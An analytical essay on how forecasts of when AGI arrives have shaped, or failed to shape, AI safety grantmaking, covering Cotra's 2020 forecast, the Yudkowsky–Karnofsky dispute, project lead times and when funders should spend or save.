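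It settles much less about which grants to make. Karnofsky thought a reasonable person could put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from 10% to 50%. If the chance is the same every year from the end of 2021, the low figure implies about a 3.5% chance of arrival in the first five years, and the high figure about 21%. A funder might have to choose between an urgent project that helps only if AI arrives in those five years and a patient one that helps only if it arrives after 2036. With the low figure, the urgent project is the better choice only if it would do at least 26 times as much good when it helps as the patient one would when it helps. With the high figure, about 2.4 times as much is enough. Two funders could therefore both accept Karnofsky's range and choose different projects.

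He more or less conceded this. He called Cotra's method a tool for thinking about dates, and said his own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at medians of 15 years or less.

### How the 2020 forecast fared

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited Cotra's report to find out why its date now looked about twenty years too late when so many of its assumptions had held up. Cotra had correctly expected that progress would come from training on far more computing power, and that people would be able to measure and extrapolate it. She was also roughly right about how much companies would be willing to spend. Yudkowsky had expected a wholly new kind of AI to upset such calculations, but it still hadn't appeared.

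Cotra's large mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. John Crox compared her assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by her colleague Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra and Davidson expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

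An error in one number, the rate at which algorithms improve, could make these forecasts years too long. The models depend on "effective" computing power, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7 times. Alexander described the distance at issue as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Covering it takes 22 years at the rate they expected and 12 at the rate Epoch measured. Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the 22 years to 13.

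Cotra told readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is more room to improve, than on easy ones like this. Cotra also chose a slower rate than the study had found, with halvings every two to three years, because she suspected that progress on narrow tests would overstate progress towards transformative AI. If she had used the 16-month figure, the 22 years would have been about 18. Her adjustment therefore accounts for more than a third of the ten-year error, and the choice of evidence accounts for most of the rest.

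Karnofsky said in 2021 that both of them tended to push their dates later, because extraordinary claims carry a burden of proof. This habit is reasonable for persuading sceptics but poor for a funder, who loses at least as much by expecting AGI too late as by expecting it too early.

The forecast still looks reasonable as an upper bound, since nothing has happened to make 2060 look too early, but it did badly on early dates. Alexander noted that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Similarly, Karnofsky said in 2021 that he would have a hard time understanding anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, but by December 2025 he put it above 50% by about 2031. He had four more years of evidence by then, so his earlier view wasn't necessarily unreasonable. But the early years matter most for urgent grants, and a funder who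 relied on the 2020 forecast would have given them too little weight.

Matthew Barnett, who has long followed AI forecasts, denies that the forecast has failed. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, which means doubling in about four years. Barnett thinks 2050 is still a reasonable median for that, and his own is 2045. This is a fair defence of the forecast as she worded it, but it doesn't help a funder worried about losing control of AI, because AI could become dangerous well before it makes the economy grow that fast.

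### What funders say they would change

In a public exchange in September 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that supports AI safety work, was asked about the 10% date, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of having arrived. The person who answered for the fund thought changes to this date were unlikely to affect the fund's decisions. Knowing for certain that AGI would arrive in a particular year of the 2020s would affect some decisions, they said, but moving the 10% date by a few years seemed "less decision relevant".

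The critic, who wanted a global moratorium on AGI, called such a shift "super decision-relevant" if it brought the 10% date to 2023 or 2024. In the critic's view, the fund could then no longer count on alignment research to produce results in time, and should put most of its resources into buying more time. Someone on the fund's side asked for examples of grants it had mistakenly made or refused because its dates were too late. The critic didn't know who had applied, but listed the kind of people and organisations the fund ought to support, and suggested that too few of them might be applying.

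The critic was right that a few years can matter when the dates are so close. But a 10% chance of AGI by 2024 leaves a 90% chance of having longer. If campaigning for a moratorium helped only in the early case and research only in the later one, campaigning would have to do nine times as much good as research to deserve the money. Campaigning might well help in both cases, which would strengthen the critic's argument but also make it depend less on the date. The fund was right to ask for a specific grant, because a forecast has influenced a grantmaker only if some decision would have gone differently without it.

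Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, can cite at least one such decision. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that as their timelines shortened, they had put more effort into filling gaps for which they had received no good applications. This meant working out what was missing and recruiting people to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. To free up time, they closed a request for proposals, though they said they would rather have had enough staff to do both. So researchers who might have applied lost an opportunity partly because a funder expected AGI sooner.

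*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The first reason it gives for the increase is that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The writer, who heads Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking, had come to expect it sooner because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' growing revenue, and daily use of AI.

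Grants became larger and decisions faster. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after the first conversation about the idea, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Claire Zabel leads a team at Coefficient Giving that works solely on what to do if transformative AI arrives in the next few years.

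The writer also thinks that most of Coefficient Giving's work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer, and says that its other AI teams hedge across different dates. The Long-Term Future Fund said something similar in 2023. Expecting an earlier date led Coefficient Giving to move faster, spend more and set up one specialised team, but it kept funding most of the same things.

Some people want estimates of when AGI will arrive to affect even grants that have nothing to do with AI. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, a grantmaker in another field argued that foundations should at least favour projects that would still be worthwhile if AGI came fairly soon. The grantmaker drew a comparison with the 2024 US election. Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, yet global health and climate funders mostly failed to prepare for his victory,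 and his administration then dismantled the US foreign aid agency and much of the country's main climate law. Those funders needed to ask which of their projects would survive either result, which they could have done without knowing who would win.

### The charge that long timelines controlled the money

Yudkowsky accepts that Open Philanthropy's dates guided its grants, and thinks this did great harm because the dates were wrong. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he set out this view and invited people with inside knowledge to refute it. He believed that two mistaken beliefs controlled funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: that AGI was probably at least 30 years away, and that AI had less than a 10% chance of ruining everything. His example of the first was Cotra's report, and of the second, Carlsmith's. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling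 him in person that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on roughly those views.

To change his mind, Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people who expected AGI sooner or feared it more had directed substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He didn't think it was enough that some staff had disagreed, or that Karnofsky had publicly given transformative AI a 10% chance by 2036. He compared Karnofsky's statement to that of a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the other passengers that it has a 10% chance of going down as early as next week.

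Several people replied that Yudkowsky was wrong about what everyone had believed. He had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford, and Toby Ord, a philosopher there, still had the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people, including Ord, had each drawn a probability distribution for AGI's arrival without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report did. This is good evidence, especially Ord's, since he could quote the original numbers. But Ord's colleagues didn't make Open Philanthropy's grants, and Yudkowsky had said in advance that private dissent wouldn't count.

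A better reply was that Open Philanthropy didn't plan its grants around its median date. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought most of its AI safety funding had gone to projects meant for earlier and more dangerous scenarios than the ones Yudkowsky described. Many staff gave those scenarios extra attention, even if they were less likely, because they thought them easier to influence. The commenter's main evidence was the 2016 statement, in which Karnofsky said AI was such a high priority because of the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A researcher whose laboratory Open Philanthropy had funded agreed, for the same reason, that a 30-year median made little difference to its technical grants.

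If they are right, Cotra's median did much less harm than Yudkowsky thinks. A funder's median would also be a poor guide to what it will fund, which would weaken the claim that the forecast guided the grants. Foundations with medians of 2050 and 2035 could both spend most of their money preparing for AGI in 2030.

Karnofsky himself answered that good predictions and good decisions are different things. A stock trader can decide well whether to buy or sell, and how to limit the risk, without a full forecast of the price. He had thought that any chance of AGI by 2036 between 10% and 50% was "plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, he spent a lot of time asking what the organization should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and trying to make sure it was doing the most important of those things.

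He also thought that following the people who predicted the earliest dates would often have made the grants worse. They mostly wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some treated spending as a goal in itself. He wouldn't want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away. MIRI's own late turn from research to policy gives his view some support.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He argued that a funder who thinks AGI is far off and probably survivable, but pays for work on the other possibility just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. Researchers would learn what the funder wanted to hear, and those who said it would get the grants. But the researcher with the funded laboratory remembered being frustrated when somebody from Open Philanthropy refused to give an opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. One refusal doesn't show that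 grantees never guessed what the funder thought, and the same researcher thought that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, though mostly because they respected its thinking.

The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of harm. Karnofsky was defending how Open Philanthropy spent its money, but Yudkowsky was at least as angry that it had used its reputation to support a date. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with parts of the reports but saw them as honest attempts to reason in public, and was glad that anybody was making them. Yudkowsky accepted that the people were earnest but still thought the result was absurd. A report can make a late date respectable even if its author labels it as uncertain, and it is hard to measure how many people worked on something else as a result.

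### Did the grants follow the forecast?

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, four years before Cotra finished her report, so the report cannot have prompted that decision. Karnofsky has said that Open Philanthropy commissioned its long reports partly to write down what staff already believed, in a form that sceptics could examine. The estimate that influenced the 2016 decision was his own 10%, and the evidence for this is good, because he explained at the time what he would have done without it.

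There is much less evidence for the years just after 2020. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky described the questions he had asked about three-, five- and ten-year scenarios but didn't list any grants that resulted from them. Yudkowsky didn't name a project that Open Philanthropy had refused because Cotra's median was 2050. Open Philanthropy also didn't work from a single forecast, so it is hard to say which one a given grant was supposed to follow. An engineer who helped Davidson with his model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, recalled that it was working by December 2021, more than a year before it was published. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

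Some grants depended on considerations other than when AGI might arrive. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had once written that it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and had chosen the smallest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts much of the online discussion of AI safety. He said in a podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023, and that Open Philanthropy could then fund only projects that obviously posed no risk to it. The podcast gave only Habryka's side, but if he is right, some urgent projects went unfunded for reasons that no forecast would have changed.

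The surge in spending in 2026 is the best case for the funders, but it has another possible explanation. Coefficient Giving said it was also spending more because it expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to be ready to use it. It was also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a commentary on one of those gifts, reported that both organisations had lowered the standard a grant must meet in 2026, and that Coefficient Giving expected much of its future funding to depend on "some extremely volatile assets", which the commentator took to mean AI companies. So if AI does well, Coefficient Giving both expects AGI sooner and has more money to give away, and we can't tell from its total spending which of the two caused the increase.

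The 2025 figures suggest that AGI timelines were not the only influence on funding. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments more than doubled that year, even though experts' timelines lengthened for much of it. New leadership and decisions already under way could explain part of the increase. The closed request for proposals is better evidence than any of the totals that timelines guide grants, because more money would have been a reason to keep it open.

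## How a project's lead time decides whether the date matters

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can change some grants and leave most alone, partly because projects differ in lead time, the time between starting a project and getting useful results. Two funders whose median estimates for AGI are 2035 and 2055 can both pay for a six-month security audit, since both expect it to finish in time. They may disagree about a doctoral programme that will produce its first independent researchers in 2034. Knowing the date would change which option is best only if there is a real chance that AGI arrives before one of the options produces useful results.

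### Eighteen months and five years

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth used lead times to argue that his colleagues can mostly ignore the date of AGI when they choose what to work on. At any moment, he reasoned, the field has some best idea for aligning an AI, and a competent team would need about 18 months to implement it, run basic tests and deploy it. (He suspected six months would be enough, but padded the figure because people underestimate how long projects take.) If AGI is further off than that, nobody needs to deploy the current idea yet, so researchers should look for a better one by working on basic understanding, through theory or experiment. His advice is the same whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred.

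Wentworth bases his 18-month figure on software engineering. He told a commenter that when a complicated software project takes longer, the engineers have usually run into an unsolved research problem or have bad managers. AI companies have sometimes needed longer for ideas that look simple. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel counted two years between the launch of GPT-4 and the release of o1, an OpenAI model that learned to reason by practising on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. But doubling Wentworth's figure to three years would weaken his argument only slightly, because three years is still short compared with ten or thirty.

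Recruiting and training people takes longer to produce results. Wentworth imagined choosing between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study and an experienced researcher who can contribute now but probably won't get much better. He thought the date matters to that choice only if AGI might come within about five years. Otherwise, he thought the field should recruit the young person and put a lot of effort into mentoring. He granted that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival, but thought it seldom changes what anyone should do.

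A commenter asked whether he would care about timelines if deployment took five years instead of 18 months. He said he would care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. A simple calculation shows why, and where the reasoning fails.

### A fast project and a slow one

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The fast one does 1 unit of good no matter when AGI arrives. The slow one does 3 units if AGI arrives after the project's lead time has passed, and none otherwise. The slow project's expected value is 3 times the chance that it finishes in time, so it is better when that chance is above one third.

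If we again assume that the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the chance of having more than *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median in years from now. The table gives the results for Wentworth's two lead times and two longer ones, along with the median at which the fast and slow projects are equally good.

| Lead time | Chance of enough time, 5-year median | 10-year median | 30-year median | Projects equally good at a median of |
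|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 3.2 years |
| 8 years | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.0 years |
| 20 years | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 12.6 years |

With an eight-year lead time, the slow project is the better choice whether the median is ten years or thirty. If the median is five years, the two projects are almost equally good. With a twenty-year lead time, the slow project is better if the median is thirty years and worse if it is ten, so a funder would need to know which median is right. Wentworth's figures of 18 months and five years fall well within the range where a median of ten or thirty years leads to the same choice.

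The result also depends on how much better the slow project is. If it does *k* times as much good as the fast one, the two are equally good when the median equals the lead time divided by log₂ *k*. A slow project with an eight-year lead time that is only 1.5 times as good is the better choice if the median is above almost 14 years, so whether the median is ten or thirty years changes which project to fund. A project with a twenty-year lead time that is ten times as good is the better choice if the median is above about six years. So there is no single lead time at which funders should start to care about the date.

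In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord does a similar calculation for a real project. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but now believes he gave that concern too much weight. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

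### When the yearly chance changes

The formula gives the same result for all forecasts with the same median. If the yearly chance of AGI rises over time, as it does on a bell curve, a project that finishes before the median date is more likely to be in time than the formula implies, and one that finishes after it is less likely. If the yearly chance falls, these errors are reversed.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AGI would become much less likely in any given year after 2030. He wrote that companies had made progress by increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold each year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent them from continuing past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. He has since moved his dates earlier, but his reasoning about what happens if this decade passes without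 AGI could still hold.

If the yearly chance of AGI arriving falls over time, the result for the twenty-year project can reverse. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years and about a 3.3% chance in each year after that. The median is still ten years, but the chance of having more than twenty years rises from 25% to 36%. The slow project is then narrowly the better choice, though a funder who knew only the median would have chosen the fast one.

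Real forecasts give long waits a higher chance than the formula does. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was four years away, but according to Forethought's essay, he also gave a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years. A constant yearly chance with the same median would make the chance of such a long wait only 1.3%. The formula therefore probably undervalues very slow projects, at least for forecasters who think progress will either take off soon or stall.

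### When AGI may be 18 months away

Wentworth made an exception for cases where AGI has a "nontrivial probability" of arriving within about 18 months. In 2022, he said most people who estimated timelines were very confident it wouldn't. Lifland and colleagues are no longer that confident. With less than 14 months left until 2028, they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before then. If the yearly chance stayed the same, an 18-month project would have a 57% chance of finishing in time at the low end of their range and 25% at the high end. An 18-month project worth three times as much as a fast one would be the better choice only at the low end. A five-year investment in a new researcher would have at most a 15% chance of producing results in time.

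Other experts still expect a long wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so someone who trusts the panel would give even a twenty-year project about a 60% chance or better of finishing before AGI arrives. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for the timing to fully explain. A researcher needs some view on which group is closer to the truth before deciding whether Wentworth's exception applies.

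A reply to Wentworth, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, accepts both of his lead times but rejects his conclusion, because AGI might come within five years. Its author expected AGI in about ten years, give or take five, but also saw about a 5% chance that some less studied kind of AI would start improving itself uncontrollably in the next five. The author therefore wanted less investment in mentoring and in research that takes many consecutive years. That 5% chance by itself is a weak reason, since it lowers the expected value of a five-year investment by only a twentieth. The post makes a better case for building a secure environment in which to test dangerous models, because the field will need one eventually and building it early wouldn't waste the effort.

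### Decisions outside research

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Zach Stein-Perlman said that some readers would mistake its claim about alignment research for a claim about all strategy. He thought that people who work on AI policy find timelines quite relevant to their decisions. The mistake is easy to make because Wentworth ends by saying that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years doesn't matter for "most actual strategic decisions".

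Wentworth asked for examples, and another commenter linked to a discussion that included slowing AI down by buying up AI chips or the companies that make them. Wentworth doubted that this would work for long. He guessed that if somebody bought all the chips, manufacturers would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years, and that if somebody bought the manufacturers, new ones would enter the market in about five years. He concluded that nobody would seriously consider such a plan unless AGI was about five years away, though the most ambitious versions might be slightly more appealing with ten years left than with thirty.

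But this argument is about how long an effect lasts, which calls for different arithmetic from lead times. A temporary measure helps only if AGI arrives before it wears off. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the chance that it arrives within five years is 3% with a median of 100 years, 11% with a median of 30, and 29% with a median of 10. The expected value of a five-year delay therefore roughly triples at each step, while the chance of finishing an 18-month project before AGI arrives hardly changes. Wentworth may still be right about chip companies, which would be very expensive to buy. For cheaper temporary measures, a threefold difference in value could easily determine whether they are worth funding.

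### Lead times that shrink or grow

A commenter called sudo asked why researchers shouldn't try to shorten the 18 months. Paying engineers to build the best current alignment idea into commercial AI models might be a waste if AGI is decades away, but very important if it is close. Wentworth replied, correctly, that this matters only when AGI may be very near, but researchers might not know when that is. If MIRI is right that they will get little warning, it is risky to wait until AGI is 18 months away before starting to deploy anything. Even if the median estimate is ten years away, a constant yearly chance implies a 10% probability that AGI arrives within the next 18 months. Keeping a usable version of the best current idea ready would be a sensible precaution.

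Another commenter, ryan_b, thought people should check whether the developments behind a forecast had happened on schedule before deploying an idea, rather than deploy it merely because a date forecast years earlier was near. This is a better way to decide when to switch from research to deployment, but somebody still has to keep a forecast and revise it.

AI may also do more of the work, which could speed up both deployment and research. Wentworth told a commenter that faster deployment would further shorten the period in which the date matters. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems, which would complete it much sooner. On this view, even theories that humans alone would need decades to make practical are worth advancing, because the AI systems will need a clear account of the problem to work on the right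 thing.

How much this helps depends on what an unfinished agenda is worth. Suppose the slow project in the example is worth a fraction *f* of its full value if AGI arrives before people finish it. With a twenty-year lead time and a ten-year median, its expected value becomes 3 × (0.25 + 0.75*f*), which beats the fast project if *f* is above 11%. One sceptical commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* guessed that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful, which would put the slow project just behind the fast one. Nobody has a good estimate of this fraction, and it could be zero if the AI researchers are untrustworthy or their owners don't let them work on the agenda. Commenters disagreed about whether the owners' permission would be necessary. Some expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, while others thought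 outsiders could pay to use models almost as good.

Lead times can also be longer than they look. Jacob Cannell pointed out that scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their designs, so by then a new theorist was too late to affect the first aeroplane. In the same comment, which Wentworth did not answer, Cannell argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already exists, and starting a research career that will produce nothing for five years is probably a mistake.

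A result has to reach the people building AGI early enough for them to use it, though the aeroplane is only one example of this. Suppose that takes five years on top of five years of training. The extra five years lower the chance of having enough time from 0.71 to 0.50 if the median estimate for AGI's arrival is ten years away, and from 0.50 to 0.25 if it is five years away. In the example, only the second drop is large enough to make the fast project better.

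### Research that pays off before it is finished

The most fundamental objection also came from sudo, who argued that some alignment ideas are worth developing only if there is plenty of time. One is to define agency, roughly what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, which could be very valuable but is unlikely to produce results without years of work. Better ways to confine an AI might gain only a few weeks, but researchers could have them soon. Wentworth's 18 months don't resolve this objection, because they cover only the time needed to deploy an existing idea. Finding a better idea might take twenty years, and with that lead time, the choice of project can depend on whether the median estimate for AGI is ten years away or thirty.

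Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. He replied that the most important progress on foundations comes from solving "convergent subproblems", which block many approaches at once. Solving one makes several new strategies possible, so researchers get useful results along the way. His own work on abstraction began with questions about agency, but he thought it might also help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. He suspected that agency work that doesn't address a shared bottleneck is entirely on the wrong track, however much time there is.

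If he is right, the worked example comes out differently. Suppose the twenty-year project delivers its 3 units of good evenly over the twenty years and stops when AGI arrives. With lead time *L*, its expected value is 3 × *m*/(*L* ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*)). This is 2.4 with a thirty-year median and 1.6 with a ten-year one, so it beats the fast project in both cases. If each result also takes 18 months to deploy, the figures fall only to 2.3 and 1.5. The fast project would then win only if the median were below about six years, compared with 12.6 years when the slow project pays off only at the end.

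So Wentworth's conclusion depends mainly on the premise that research produces useful results along the way. If it does, the slow project would still be the better choice even with a deployment time of three years instead of 18 months, whether the median estimate for AGI is ten years away or thirty. But if a twenty-year research programme is useful only once it is complete, the date matters however short deployment is.

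Wentworth's research plans rely on this premise too. The first version of *The Plan*, which sets out his research priorities, gives a median timeline of 10 to 15 years and a better than even chance that starting with the foundations will work in time. In *The Plan* (2023), he says he works on problems that obstruct many possible plans, so that his research doesn't depend on any one of them. In *The Plan* (2025), he intends to stay on foundations "until very late in the game" even if timelines are short. He would hand some of the work to AI, but expects human understanding to remain the main limit, since people would have to tell real progress from worthless output.

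It is less clear that the research has produced useful results along the way. Wentworth mostly studies natural abstraction, the idea that some concepts fit the physical world so well that very different minds would all use them. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules soon wipe out all the information that could help predict the gas, except for a few quantities such as its total energy and the number of molecules. A human and a superintelligence would therefore have to summarise it in the same way. *The Plan* describes his main mathematical result on such summaries as a "foothold" and the search for the next one as "wide open". One reader thought progress had been slow given how close Wentworth had said he was. The result may prove important, but it isn't yet a method that engineers could deploy in 18 months. MIRI gave up on its own foundational research in 2020 partly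 because the work was moving too slowly for the time left. That would have been a weaker reason to stop if the partial results had been useful by themselves.

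## Whether to spend money now or save it

A funder that can't decide which project to back can save the money. If invested well, the money may pay for more researchers in ten years than it would today. But if AGI arrives in year eight and goes badly, any money the funder hasn't spent by then will have done nothing to prevent the harm.

### A rule for one dollar

Suppose a dollar spent on prevention does 1 unit of good if AGI hasn't arrived when the funder spends it, and none if it has. Invested at a yearly return *r*, a dollar grows to (1 + *r*)^*t* dollars after *t* years. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median arrival date is *m* years away, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). The expected good from waiting is therefore (1 + *r*)^*t* × 2^(−*t*/*m*), which is more than 1 when ln(1 + *r*) is greater than (ln 2)/*m*. For ordinary returns,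 saving does more good than spending roughly when the rate of return is higher than the yearly chance of AGI.

A median of ten years makes that chance about 6.9% a year, and a median of thirty makes it about 2.3%. At a 5% return, a dollar held for ten years grows to $1.63. Its expected value is $0.81 with the ten-year median and $1.29 with the thirty-year one, so a funder with the ten-year median should spend the dollar now and a funder with the thirty-year median should save it.

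In other words, a funder should save if its money will double in less time than its median estimate of the wait for AGI. At a 5% return, money doubles in about 14 years. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) put the historical return on shares in large American companies at about 8.5%, which doubles money in eight and a half years. At that return, even the funder with the ten-year median should save, because a dollar held has an expected value of $1.13. Two funders with the same AGI timeline can therefore reach opposite decisions if they expect different returns from the stock market.

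### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, a funder should spend either everything this year or nothing, because the last dollar spent in a year is assumed to do as much good as the first. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. If that holds for everything a funder pays for, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of the remaining money each year. The share is (*λ* − 0.3*ρ*)/0.7, where *λ* is (ln 2)/*m* and *ρ* is ln(1 + *r*). At a 5% return, the share is 7.8% a year with a ten-year median and 1.2% with a thirty-year one.

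Diminishing returns therefore favour spreading the money out, but the best rate of spending still varies more than sixfold with the expected date of AGI. A funder who spends at the rate for a thirty-year median when the ten-year median is right loses about 23% of the good it could have expected to do, and a funder who makes the opposite mistake loses about 34%. The return on investments matters less than it did under the simple rule. At a return of 8.5%, a funder with the ten-year median should still spend 6.4% a year, whereas under the simple rule it would save every dollar.

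Funders have a reason to spend sooner because other donors will bring money later. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November IPO price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. But suppose total spending on AI safety grows fivefold in three years, and the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to total spending that year. A dollar saved for three years would then have to grow by 71% a year to do as much good as a dollar spent now. Buying shares in AI companies wouldn't solve this, because the new donors' wealth is in the same shares and will grow along with the saver's.

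Expected money can also fail to appear. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, and $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the next month. A foundation that had spent its whole endowment because it expected richer donors to follow would have regretted it.

The chance to learn which grants work could be a reason to save or to spend now. A funder who waits can see which approaches succeed, but only if somebody pays to try them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, gives the example of MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety. When the foundation made its first grant to MATS, $250,000 in 2019, the programme was a side project of some people linked to Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several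 cohorts a year of around 100 people. Berger picked this grant because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about small early grants in general. Still, a funder who waited until 2026 to start a similar programme could not buy the seven years of experience that MATS has gained.

A long lead time favours spending now only if the yearly chance of AGI is rising. If the chance is constant, a five-year lead time lowers the value of a grant made today and a grant made later by the same proportion. The forecaster whose bell curve is centred on the end of 2040, with a standard deviation of four years, expects the chance to rise. On that forecast, a dollar held for ten years from the end of 2026 at 5% has an expected value of 1.37 if it then buys something useful at once. If the grant needs five years to produce results, the held dollar is worth only 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the same grant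 made immediately.

One reason to save is that some investments gain value as AI advances. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original money. If money grows tenfold, saving it matches spending it today even if there is only a 10% chance that it will be useful later.

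MacAskill and Davidson also reject the rule's assumption that saved money becomes worthless when AGI arrives. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI can do the work of people who are now hard to hire. Suppose a dollar does a fraction *f* as much good after AGI as before it. If the median estimate for AGI is ten years away and savings earn 5% a year, holding the dollar for ten years has an expected value of 1.63 × (0.5 + 0.5*f*). Saving it does more good than spending it now if *f* is above 23%, which is a fairly easy condition to meet if AI researchers are cheap, capable and willing to follow instructions.

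MacAskill and Davidson discuss reasons to doubt the case for waiting, including that new money may crowd out the saver's and that a donor's values may drift while the money grows. They think the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving well at scale may require years of learning from real projects, which no amount of AI labour could shorten. The biggest difficulty for a safety funder is that people may lose control of AI during the intelligence explosion. The case for waiting is more persuasive for a foundation that expects humanity to keep control and mainly wants to influence what happens next.

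### Formal models of timing

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first considered a similar question about the timing of work. Toby Ord argued that people trying to reduce existential risk should mostly start by setting the field's direction and helping it grow, and leave direct work on the problem until later. Growing a field is like saving money because both give up results now for more capacity later.

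Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about when the work will be needed. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that. In his first model, the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total resources ever put into it, so an extra unit of work is worth more where that total will be smaller. The relative value of work on the early case is the product of three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how relevant today's work would be to each, and how much more work the late case will eventually receive. His colleagues' median estimates of these ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

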